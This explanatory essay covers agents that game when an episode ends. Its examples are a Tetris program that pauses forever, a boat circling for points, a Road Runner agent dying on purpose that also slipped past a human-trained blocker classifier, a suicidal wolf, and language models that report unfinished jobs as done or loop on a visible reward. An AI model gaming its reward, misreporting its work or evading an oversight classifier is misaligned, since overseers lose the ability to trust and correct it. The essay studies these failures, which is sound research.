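# Agents that manipulate when an episode ends

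## What an episode is, and why its end matters to a learning agent

Computer programs that work towards a score can sometimes do well by controlling when the scoring stops. One program playing Tetris paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it and left it paused, so the program never lost. Other programs have killed their own characters, shut down the test that would have graded them, or reported a job as finished when it was not.

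Most of these programs come from *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A little of the theory is enough to work out when controlling the end of a task increases a program's reward, and roughly by how much.

### Scoring an agent

The *agent* is the program that chooses actions. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to events in the task, such as +1 for every step a robot stays upright or -1 for every step a robot spends in a maze. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

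The quantity that training pushes up is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually weighted less:

$$G = r_1 + g\,r_2 + g^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $g = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps shrinks a reward to about 37% of its value. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that might go on forever, so that policies can still be ranked when their undiscounted rewards would all be infinite. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, adds two more intuitive reasons. People prefer to get the same reward sooner, and there is always some chance that the future reward never arrives. On the second reading, $g = 0.9$ can stand for a 10% chance at each step of not reaching the next one, which makes the discount factor a guess about when the task will end.

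An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which a designer adds up the score. The event or rule that ends it is called the *episode boundary*. Nothing after the boundary counts toward that score, and the next episode starts fresh.

The boundary of an episode is obvious in a board game but a little odd for a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the episode is one complete response and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or hits a maximum length, so stopping is one of the model's own actions, available at every step. The reward typically comes all at once, at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1.

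### Termination and truncation

Episodes end in two ways, and a learning algorithm has to treat them differently. *Termination* has a cause inside the task, such as victory, death or a fall. In *truncation*, something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops an episode that could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports the two as separate signals. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them.

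The difference matters because most algorithms learn by estimating the *value* of each state, the return the agent can expect from there on. After a single step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state slightly towards a target. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for a task that has no natural time limit. If the task terminated, the target is the reward $r$ from that step. Otherwise, even if the step ended in a time-out, the target is $r + g\,V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the current estimate for the state the agent has just reached. Filling in unseen rewards with the agent's own estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

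After termination, there is no future reward to estimate. The usual way to model this is with an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. The reward there is always zero, so the state's value is zero. It would be wrong to assign a value of zero after truncation.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step with a discount factor of $g = 0.99$, and the algorithm estimates the value of walking well at 100. If the robot falls, the target is 1. If time runs out while it is still walking, the target should be $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. A programmer who records the time-out as a fall gives the algorithm a target of 1 even though the robot was walking well.

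Whether the end of an episode counts as termination or truncation changes what an agent learns to do. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the car is not penalized for driving in a way that would make it crash just past the line. If the finish counts as truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, so it goes somewhat slower and reaches the line in better condition.

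A stronger demonstration comes from robot learning, where a human expert can intervene by hitting an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which the stop counted as termination and the added reward for interventions was zero throughout, so nothing explicitly penalised being stopped. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and this made its success rate on the task collapse. An early end cut off all the other rewards the policy could have collected, and that loss outweighed everything else. The remedy was to record the stop as a truncation and keep using the next state's value in the update.

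A version of the same problem arises when a language model's response reaches the length limit. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), an 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of one model's responses at the start of training. Those responses typically scored 0 for accuracy because the final answer was missing, even if the model was on its way to a correct one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of the calculation made training markedly more stable. Leaving them out is cruder than bootstrapping because it doesn't estimate how the response would have gone, but it avoids recording an interruption as a failure.

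### What an ending is worth

Take the simplest possible task, with a constant reward $r$ at every step and no end. Call its value $V$. One step from now the agent will have collected $r$ and will face exactly the same prospect again, discounted once, so $V = r + gV$, and therefore

$$V = \frac{r}{1-g}.$$

With a discount factor of $g = 0.99$, a reward of -1 per step makes continuing forever worth -100. An agent that can end the episode for a one-off penalty of less than 100 gets a higher return by doing so. With a reward of +1 per step, continuing forever is worth 100, so the agent does better by avoiding any ending worth less than that, even one that the designer considers a success and rewards with 50.

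Timing follows from the same formula. If an ending pays $E$ and the agent takes it after $n$ more steps, the total comes to

$$\frac{r}{1-g} + g^n\left(E - \frac{r}{1-g}\right).$$

When $E$ is greater than the value of continuing, the bracket is positive and each step of delay shrinks the gain, so the agent does best to end the episode immediately. When $E$ is less, the bracket is negative and delay shrinks the loss, so the agent does best never to end it. For example, with a reward of -1 per step and -20 for exiting, leaving at once is worth -20, while leaving after 50 steps is worth about -52.

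The discount factor $g$ affects how bad an ending has to be before the agent will stay. A reward of -1 per step makes continuing worth -10 at $g = 0.9$ and -1,000 at $g = 0.999$, so a designer who adjusts $g$ for technical reasons also changes this threshold.

Gao works through this in a small grid with two exits, worth +1 and -1, and a robot that moves in an unintended direction one time in five. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot takes a long, safe route to the good exit. When the penalty exceeds about 1.63 per step, the best policy from the starting square is to walk to the bad exit, which is four moves away, while the good exit is five. If each step instead earns any positive reward, the best policy is to avoid both exits and wander around the grid for as long as possible.

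None of this would happen if the task had no end. In an endless task, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every option by the same $1/(1-g)$, so it changes no decision. In a task that can end, the same subtraction lowers the value of every other state but leaves the absorbing state at zero, which can change the agent's decisions.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI-style agents, which are mathematical idealisations of a learner that could cope with any computable environment. In such an agent's model of the world, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death, and showed that an agent maximising its return treats death exactly like entering an absorbing state with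 reward zero. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, but if rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggested that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, by making an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, but acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

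*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes treating the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next rather than as death. This disagreement is about how to interpret ideal agents. It doesn't affect the ordinary case, where the zero after termination is a convention that programmers build into the algorithm.

The convention causes trouble even when nobody sets the rewards by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a classifier that judges how closely each action resembles an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common formula for this reward can never go negative. In their toy example, an expert takes two steps to a goal, earning about 0.3 for the first and 0.48 for the second. An agent that steps forward, steps back and then repeats the expert's route collects the 0.3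 twice. With a discount factor of $g = 0.99$, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert. The other common formula is always negative, which pushes agents to end the episode early.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that rewards that can be either positive or negative overcome both. But Kostrikov and colleagues noted that, with one such reward, agents early in training behave so unlike experts that their rewards are mostly negative, and they commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. They proposed also learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending an episode no longer gives zero reward by default.

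### Ignoring a boundary and moving it

Two different failures have similar descriptions. An agent may ignore whatever happens after a fixed episode boundary, or it may make the episode end earlier or later.

Pardo and colleagues give a simple example of the first, which they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave and receives a reward of -1 at every later step. The episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to wait in A until the final step and then jump. In their simulated-robot experiments, a one-legged hopper learned a similar strategy, throwing itself forward as its time ran out.

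Jumping at the last moment is correct if the task really ends with the episode. If the time limit was only a convenience for training, jumping is a mistake, and bootstrapping corrects it. At $g = 0.99$, the trap is worth -100, so the jump is worth $1 - 99 = -98$, which is worse than staying put.

The agent in the Last Moment problem has no influence over the clock, but other agents can affect when an episode ends by pausing the game, dying, resigning, crashing their opponent or announcing that they have finished. Bootstrapping past a time limit doesn't stop an agent from pausing, because a paused game still gives zero reward per step however far ahead the algorithm looks. The two failures are related, since an agent benefits from moving the end of an episode only because of the rewards and penalties this excludes or includes. But manipulation needs its own remedies, which are to change the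 reward for ending the episode or to remove the agent's control over when it ends.

An agent can move a boundary in three ways:

- It can postpone the end. This pays whenever continuing is worth more than the ending. A lost game on pause earns nothing per step, and nothing is better than a loss. Even a temporary delay helps if the agent discounts, since a penalty of 100 put off for 100 steps at $g = 0.99$ weighs only about 37.
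- It can bring the end forward. This pays when the ending, even a bad one, beats what the agent expects from carrying on. Dying on purpose to escape a stream of small penalties is the plainest case.
- It can declare the end reached. This is possible where the boundary depends on a signal that the agent itself produces, such as a message that the job is done.

Per-step rewards explain fairly well why an agent would postpone or hasten the end of an episode, but they explain much less about why it would declare a job finished. In the usual language-model setting, there is one reward at the end and no discounting, so the passage of time doesn't itself change the reward. The score depends on what the grader can see when the model stops. If the grader cannot tell a finished job from an unfinished one that the model describes as finished, both earn the same score, and the unfinished one is often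 easier to produce.

### Specification gaming

All three are forms of *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Many researchers call it *reward hacking*. In their leading example, which doesn't involve the end of an episode, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description, since the learning algorithm worked properly, and they expect a better algorithm to find more such loopholes in the same description.

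For a long time, researchers shared cases like this mostly as funny stories and warnings. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had merged several earlier lists with new contributions into a public collection of around 60 cases. The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), presents 26 accounts, 16 of them newly written down by the scientists involved. It follows up a 2020 collection of similar stories from research on simulated evolution. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests built to see whether a system would misbehave, in favour of behaviour that surprised people working on something else. This makes the stories better evidence that such behaviour arises without anyone looking for it. They are still poor evidence of how often it arises, because collectors choose surprising cases and nobody keeps a matching list of agents that played their games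 to the end.

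## A Tetris program that pauses before it loses

Tom Murphy wrote the program that left Tetris on pause. He wanted a general method for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. He presented the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) at a joke conference on April Fools' Day, with a note saying that the work was real. The method uses two programs. *Learnfun* analyzes a short sample of a person's play to infer what counts as progress, and *Playfun* then searches for button presses that produce more of it.

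Playfun plays each game once, very slowly, looking ahead before every move. It doesn't train a policy over many episodes, and nobody wrote a reward for Tetris, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

### How learnfun infers progress

The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store important facts, such as the player's position, score and remaining lives, at fixed places in this memory. Murphy assumed that winning always consists of increasing some of these numbers. Learnfun reads the memory at every frame of the recording, 60 times a second, and looks for numbers that tend to rise. It ignores the picture and the sound.

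A single byte is often not enough. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. But the pair of numbers does keep rising if you compare the worlds first and use the levels only to break ties:

$$(w_1, l_1) < (w_2, l_2) \quad\text{if } w_1 < w_2, \text{ or if } w_1 = w_2 \text{ and } l_1 < l_2.$$

This is a *lexicographic ordering*, the rule dictionaries use to order words. It works for lists of any length and handles scores too large for one byte.

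To build an ordering, learnfun starts with an empty list and adds one memory location at a time. It picks each one at random from the locations that break at least one tie without ever making the list as a whole decrease, and stops when none remain. Real play includes setbacks, such as Mario stepping back to get around an obstacle, so learnfun builds many orderings from different parts of the recording. It makes 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart.

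Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight. It ranks all the values the ordering took during the recording on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the rank at the first frame from the rank at the last. An ordering that begins at its lowest value and finishes at its highest gets a weight close to 1. If it finishes lower than it began, it gets 0 and has no further effect.

This procedure does not distinguish progress in the game from the passage of time. A counter that increases by one each frame starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest, so it looks like an excellent measure of winning. A one-byte counter returns to zero after about four seconds, but an ordering can put a second byte in front of it that counts the overflows. Together, the two bytes can rise for 18 minutes.

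### How playfun searches

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console. It can save the exact state of the game, try button presses and return to the saved state, which Murphy calls time travel. His first attempt tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and kept the best one, but Mario did no more than twitch in place. Playfun therefore assembles its moves mostly from ten-frame snippets of the human recording, using the common ones more often.

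Playfun could pause a game because these snippets included presses of the start button. A player needs that button to get through the opening menus, but it also pauses a game in progress. Murphy's recordings of Tetris and Bubble Bobble both contained presses of it, so playfun could press it at any time.

At any moment, playfun keeps 40 *futures*, which are sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long (800 frames is about 13 seconds of play). The first ten frames of each future are a candidate for the next move. Playfun tests each candidate as follows:

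1. It restores the current state of the game and plays the candidate's ten frames.
2. From there it plays out each of the 40 futures in turn, and uses the weighted orderings to compare the memory at the end with the memory before the move.
3. It adds up the results of the futures that show an improvement.

Playfun commits to the candidate with the highest total. It then drops the five worst futures, replaces another seven with altered copies of the best one, and starts again. Each sixth of a second of play takes about 1,600 trial runs, and Murphy's computer needed about an hour to produce 16 seconds of it.

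Because of the third step, a future that goes badly adds nothing to a candidate move's total rather than lowering it. Bad results do count when playfun decides which futures to drop.

### The two pauses

Playfun was terrible at Tetris. It spent several seconds going in and out of the menu before it started a game. Murphy called the way it stacked pieces worse than random, perhaps because each placed piece earns a few points and so looks like progress wherever it lands. It never completed a line. As the screen filled up, the play improved slightly, probably because some of the futures playfun simulated now reached the end of the game. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, playfun paused by pressing start, and it did not unpause. Murphy quoted "the only winning move is not to play" from the film *WarGames*.

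In Bubble Bobble, where a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles and pops them, playfun got further than Murphy had in his own recording. On its last life, in a difficult position, it paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

This pause helped because playfun keeps searching while the game is paused. A thousand frames allow a hundred rounds of search, enough to replace about 1,200 futures. Eventually playfun found a good one by chance and used it.

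Murphy tentatively suggested that a paused game looked like modest progress because numbers such as the current position in the music kept rising. He was writing about Bubble Bobble and gave no separate explanation for Tetris. The same one may well apply, though, because some of the orderings learned from the Tetris recording appeared to him to be frame counters, rising smoothly from beginning to end.

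Some invented numbers show how it could produce both results. Suppose such a counter makes each of 40 futures played from a paused game register a rise of 1, so pausing totals 40. If every future played from the running game ends in defeat and registers no rise, resuming totals 0 and the game stays paused. But if just one of those futures kills several monsters for a rise of 100, the program resumes. The program found such a future in Bubble Bobble, but there may have been no comparable future in Tetris with the stack at the top of the screen.

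Murphy had already seen the program favor waiting without using the start button. During development, the snippet "press no buttons" sometimes gained so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting, which he blamed on the frame counters and the music. He dealt with this by capping the weights and keeping some futures completely random.

Banning the start button would have easily stopped the pausing. Murphy found the program's use of the button annoying but was reluctant to ban it, since in Bubble Bobble it seemed to help the search discard bad futures. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, which would give it the extra search without affecting the game. That might not have helped with Tetris, though, because playfun could also stall forever by skipping every turn.

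The alternative is to fix the objective. In a 2013 forum discussion, *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu proposed giving less and less weight to numbers that go up no matter what. But Patashu noted that such a number might stop rising while the character is dying, which would make it one of the few things in memory that distinguish dying from surviving.

### Whether the program was avoiding defeat

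Retellings usually attribute a simpler goal to the program. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the public list that Krakovna and colleagues described, the Tetris entry describes playfun as pausing "to avoid losing". Kotaku described an AI that tried to get the highest possible score. The Dish's *The Turing Tetris* (2013) quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that the program linked button presses to the memory locations holding the score and favoured actions that raised the score.

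Marcus was right that playfun adjusts the weights of its snippets according to results. But nobody told the program where the score was, and the score was only one of many rising numbers that learnfun identified. The search chose each move and had no explicit penalty for losing.

In other games, playfun threw lives away. After finally getting Mario cleanly through World 1-2, it made him jump into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believed this was the best future available, since dying set Mario back by only one screen and the objective didn't include lives. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get back to the corner where the dinosaur starts.

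This method has trouble detecting even a fatal mistake. Murphy points out that a game's memory changes little when the player dies and changes a lot only when the game resets. A future therefore has to run past the reset before the method can detect the damage, which is why he needed futures as long as 800 frames.

The timing is the best evidence for the usual account. If rising counters fully explained the pauses, pausing would be attractive at any time, yet the Tetris pause came just before the losing piece and the long Bubble Bobble pause came on the last life. The likeliest reason is that ordinary play offers bigger gains than a pause until the futures turn bad. On that reading, playfun reacted to approaching defeat only because the gains disappeared, so "avoiding defeat" is a fair description of the pause's effect but misleading about the program's objective. Removing the counters from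 the objective and running Tetris again would have tested this, but Murphy reports no such run.

Postponing defeat in Tetris is also legitimate. The standard mode of Nintendo's version cannot be won, so even the best player can only delay the end by clearing lines. Nintendo Life (2022) reported on an AI that kept a game going for over an hour, until the software crashed. *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat 'Tetris'* (Hamilton, 2024) describes how Willis Gibson, aged 13, became the first person to officially "beat" the game by breaking it. Playfun postponed the end by pausing the game, whereas those players did it by playing well.

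### A boat that never finished its race

A better-known case did involve reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

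The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The boat postponed the end of the episode without pausing the game. It kept circling to collect points, which it could no longer do once it crossed the finish line. Circling scored higher than finishing, so unlike playfun, the boat gave up nothing by its own measure.

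OpenAI proposed three ways of preventing this kind of result. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI acknowledged that this last approach could go wrong, because an agent trained on racing games that barely penalise leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious. OpenAI presented all three as research directions and did not report trying any of them on the boat-racing agent.

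A miniature version of the problem has since become a standard test. In the Boat Race gridworld, an agent moves around a small circular track and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model well behind the current ones, ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued after its reasoning included a note that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, completed laps and averaged 48 on the hidden score, compared with about 13 for GPT-5-mini.

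Telling the model its task helps somewhat. When Çağatan and Zhao told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from -9 to 22. They also trained smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Models of every size settled into the back-and-forth loop, and a bonus for more varied choices did not stop this.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. The rewards also seem to be part of the problem. The larger trained models earned about 22 visible points per episode from looping, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 from its laps, so the rewards would have favored laps only slightly even if a model had discovered them.

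Unlike in CoastRunners, looping can't prolong an episode in this test, because every episode has a fixed limit of 50 steps. Repeatedly rewarding the same small achievement is enough to produce a loop, even when the agent can't delay the end of the episode.

### A pancake kept off the floor

In a hobby project from 2018, a maker set out to train a simulated robot arm to make pancakes, beginning with a pancake in a pan. The maker described the project on the website of Unity, a company that produces software for building games. The arm earned a small reward for every frame, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The maker expected the arm to learn to keep the pancake in the pan for as long as possible.

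Instead, the arm flung the pancake as far as it could, to maximise its time in the air. (*Specification Gaming Examples* describes it as throwing the pancake as high as possible, which isn't quite what the maker wrote.) The throw delayed the end of the episode slightly, but the maker points out that holding the pancake in the pan would have earned more.

Unlike the boat, the pancake robot was stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that beats all small variations on it but is worse than some quite different policy. A slightly stronger throw keeps the pancake up slightly longer, so training can improve the throw step by step, but a half-learned attempt at balancing may just drop the pancake. A better learning algorithm might have fixed this robot without changing the reward, whereas in CoastRunners it would only have made the boat circle more efficiently.

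The maker changed the reward anyway. The arm still earned a little for every frame, but now it also got points for keeping the pancake close to the centre of the pan. With this reward, it held the pancake in the pan until the end of the session, though its movements were jittery.

The next robot had to carry butter along a counter to a plate. Reaching the plate earned 2 points and ended the session, and the robot lost 0.05 points every frame to encourage speed. It also received a small reward each frame for being close to the plate, which the maker at first set too high. The robot drove as close to the plate as it could, then stopped and collected points for the rest of the session. Waiting gained points whenever the closeness reward exceeded 0.05, and enough frames of waiting earned more than the 2 points for delivering the butter. After the maker rebalanced the rewards, the robot performed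 well.

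## Game agents that die on purpose: Road Runner and the wolf

Playfun, the boat and the pancake robot all delay the end of an episode, but other agents have learned to get themselves killed. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents died on purpose because they could then keep scoring on an easier part of the game. In a Chinese game about wolves and sheep, a wolf ran into a rock because that ended the scoring, including a steady loss of points.

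### Dying to replay Level 1

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird running along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases it. According to *OCAtari* (2023), which describes a set of Atari games for training agents, the player starts with three lives and loses one if the coyote catches the bird, a truck or falling rock hits it, or it runs off a cliff. The player earns 100 points for eating a seed and 1,000 for getting the coyote run over, according to *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021). The player does not lose points for dying.

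*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes neural-network agents that exploit the rules of Road Runner by dying at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1. They score more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

As an invented example, suppose each replay of the repeated stretch earns 2,000 points, and the agent plays Level 2 so badly that it earns only 300 points per life there. If it moves on to Level 2 with all three lives, it earns 900 more points. If it uses two lives on replays and takes only the last one to Level 2, it earns 4,300.

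*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) had already listed Road Runner among eight Atari games with a *score exploit*, a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. An agent can find these exploits just by making occasional random moves. The paper's best agent averaged about 49,000 points at Road Runner, but you can't tell from that score how many of the points came from getting further into the game.

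### A classifier that blocks fatal moves

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without ever causing a catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was any death on Level 1. Most deaths there come from touching the coyote, which a player can easily avoid by running away, so an overseer needs no skill at the game to prevent them.

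For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a move that would kill it, the researcher blocked the move and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate these decisions. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

Letting a fatal move through was worse than stopping a harmless one, so the researchers tuned the blocker to block too many moves rather than too few, as long as the agent could still learn the game. After each blocked move in Road Runner, the agent had to choose again. The blocker always allowed the move it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had a move left.

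In the other two games, Pong and Space Invaders, the catastrophes were simpler and the blocker stopped all of them. In Road Runner, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new way to die, by moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting for the coyote to kill it. The Road Runner looked different there than in the training data, which is presumably why the blocker missed it.

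The agent's reward fell during a few earlier bursts of deaths, so those were ordinary failures of the blocker, but the deaths in the corner came with higher reward. Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent also had a reason to keep any it found, because it got a penalty and no replay when the blocker recognised a death, but got the replay without a penalty when the blocker missed one.

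The repair was quick. The researchers went through the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and trained it again. The average death rates were:

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The figure for the first blocker is an average over a run that began with millions of frames with few deaths, so it understates how badly the blocker was doing by the end. The corrected blocker cut deaths by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

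This kind of oversight also takes more human time as the agent learns to avoid catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate that time by multiplying the seconds needed per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. But once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. In Road Runner, supervising the agent until it reached Level 2 would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude.

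### Why large penalties did not end the deaths

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues let the agent die but penalized it heavily for dying. The penalty in Road Runner exceeded the best score of an unsupervised agent by 15,000, so no replay could make up for it. Deaths became far less common than with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

The likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on other things. Once an agent stops dying, it no longer experiences the consequences of dying. Further training gradually changes the network until the agent tries the fatal move again and has to relearn to avoid it.

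Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation only in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted this 0.012 times per episode. Making it always choose its most probable action did not help, as the rate was then 0.079. When they stopped learning updates instead, the rate fell to 0.003, and with both changes it fell to zero. In an agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3.

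In Road Runner, the penalised agent sometimes got stuck for a while in a policy of dying quickly, which brought it large negative rewards. These deaths can't have been the score exploit, because they lost points. So the penalty removed the reason to die, but the agent still sometimes died quickly because its learning was unstable.

### Counting each life as an episode

The agent has an incentive to replay Level 1 only because its return includes rewards it receives after it dies. If the designer counts each lost life as the end of an episode, the learning algorithm treats death as a termination and gives everything after it a value of zero. In the invented example, dying at the end of Level 1 is now worth nothing, while going on to Level 2 is worth 300 points, so the agent should go on, however badly it plays Level 2. The game still sends it back to Level 1 when it dies, but the points it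 earns there no longer count in favour of the move that killed it.

This works because Road Runner only adds points, so staying alive can't be worth less than zero. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) note in *Observe and Look Further* that agents naturally become risk-averse for the same reason when losing a life ends the episode.

Ending a training episode at each lost life was common in early work on Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes how an influential 2015 system did this in training, though its test episodes lasted for the whole game. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) found the rule essential for matching that system's performance, and reports that it helped considerably in the submarine game Seaquest. It defends the rule by arguing that it is hard to imagine a situation where losing a life would be the best policy. In Road Runner, losing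 a life can be the best policy, at least for an agent that can't yet play Level 2.

However, the rule gives the agent a false picture of the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the broken bricks stay broken after a lost life, so the next life depends on how the last one went. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for this research, reports that the rule improves results in some simpler games. But it hurts in others, because the agent can't learn the real consequences of losing a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, Bellemare and colleagues got an average score of 143 with the rule and 1,127 without it.

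*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, not whenever the agent loses a life, partly because agents meant to be general shouldn't rely on information specific to one kind of game. Dopamine also turns the lost-life rule off by default. Researchers who follow this advice therefore keep the incentive to die in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues list the rule among the settings for their Space Invaders agent but not for their Road Runner agent, and they don't report testing it against the score exploit. The argument that it would work is strong but theoretical.

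### The wolf that ran into a rock

The same rule would not help with the wolf, because its death already ended the episode. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes a wolf that was supposed to catch as many sheep as possible. It gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 points for every second of delay. After training it for 20,000 iterations, the designers found that it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock instead.

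The story went viral in China, where many people saw their own burnout in it. One person compared the wolf to temporary workers who lose their youth by the second while chasing promotions they will never get.

Leave discounting aside, and suppose the wolf crashes at second $c$. Its return is $-1 - 0.1c$. If it chases sheep until the time runs out at second $T$ and catches nothing, its return is $-0.1T$. The crash is better when

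$$-1 - 0.1c > -0.1T, \quad\text{that is, when } T > c + 10.$$

So a wolf that won't catch anything loses fewer points by crashing into the rock if more than ten seconds remain. The points already lost don't affect the choice, since the wolf has lost them either way. In the last ten seconds, crashing loses more points than waiting for the episode to end, so a wolf that has caught nothing does better to keep running around.

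ChinAI gives no time limit for the game. If we assume 20 seconds, a crash at one second scores -1.1 and a fruitless chase scores -2. A chase that succeeds at ten seconds, if that ends the episode, scores $10 - 1 = 9$. If the wolf succeeds with probability $p$, chasing is the better choice when

$$9p - 2(1-p) > -1.1,$$

which works out to $p > 0.9/11$, or about 8%.

This threshold is low, since a wolf that caught a sheep in one chase out of ten would do better by hunting. But a beginner may well fall below it, and a wolf that dies after one second gets no practice. The threshold also depends on the time limit. With 60 seconds instead of 20, a wolf loses 6 points in a fruitless chase and needs a success rate of about 33% to make hunting worthwhile. With 11 seconds, a crash at one second scores the same as a fruitless chase, so any chance of success is enough.

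A larger penalty for hitting the rock would also have removed the incentive to crash. With a 2-point penalty and the assumed limit of 20 seconds, a crash could never score higher than a chase that caught nothing.

### Exploit or poor learning

Some people who discussed the story online questioned the rewards, but Sdust, one of the designers, said the main problem was too little training. The results support Sdust, because the wolf improved with more iterations and eventually learned to catch sheep. ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards.

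The wolf crashed because it had not yet learned to play well. A perfect wolf would hunt, because catching a sheep scores far more than dying. The wolf was therefore more like the pancake robot, which mainly needed to learn better, than the boat in CoastRunners, which exploited its rewards.

I think this lets the wolf's rewards off too lightly, though.

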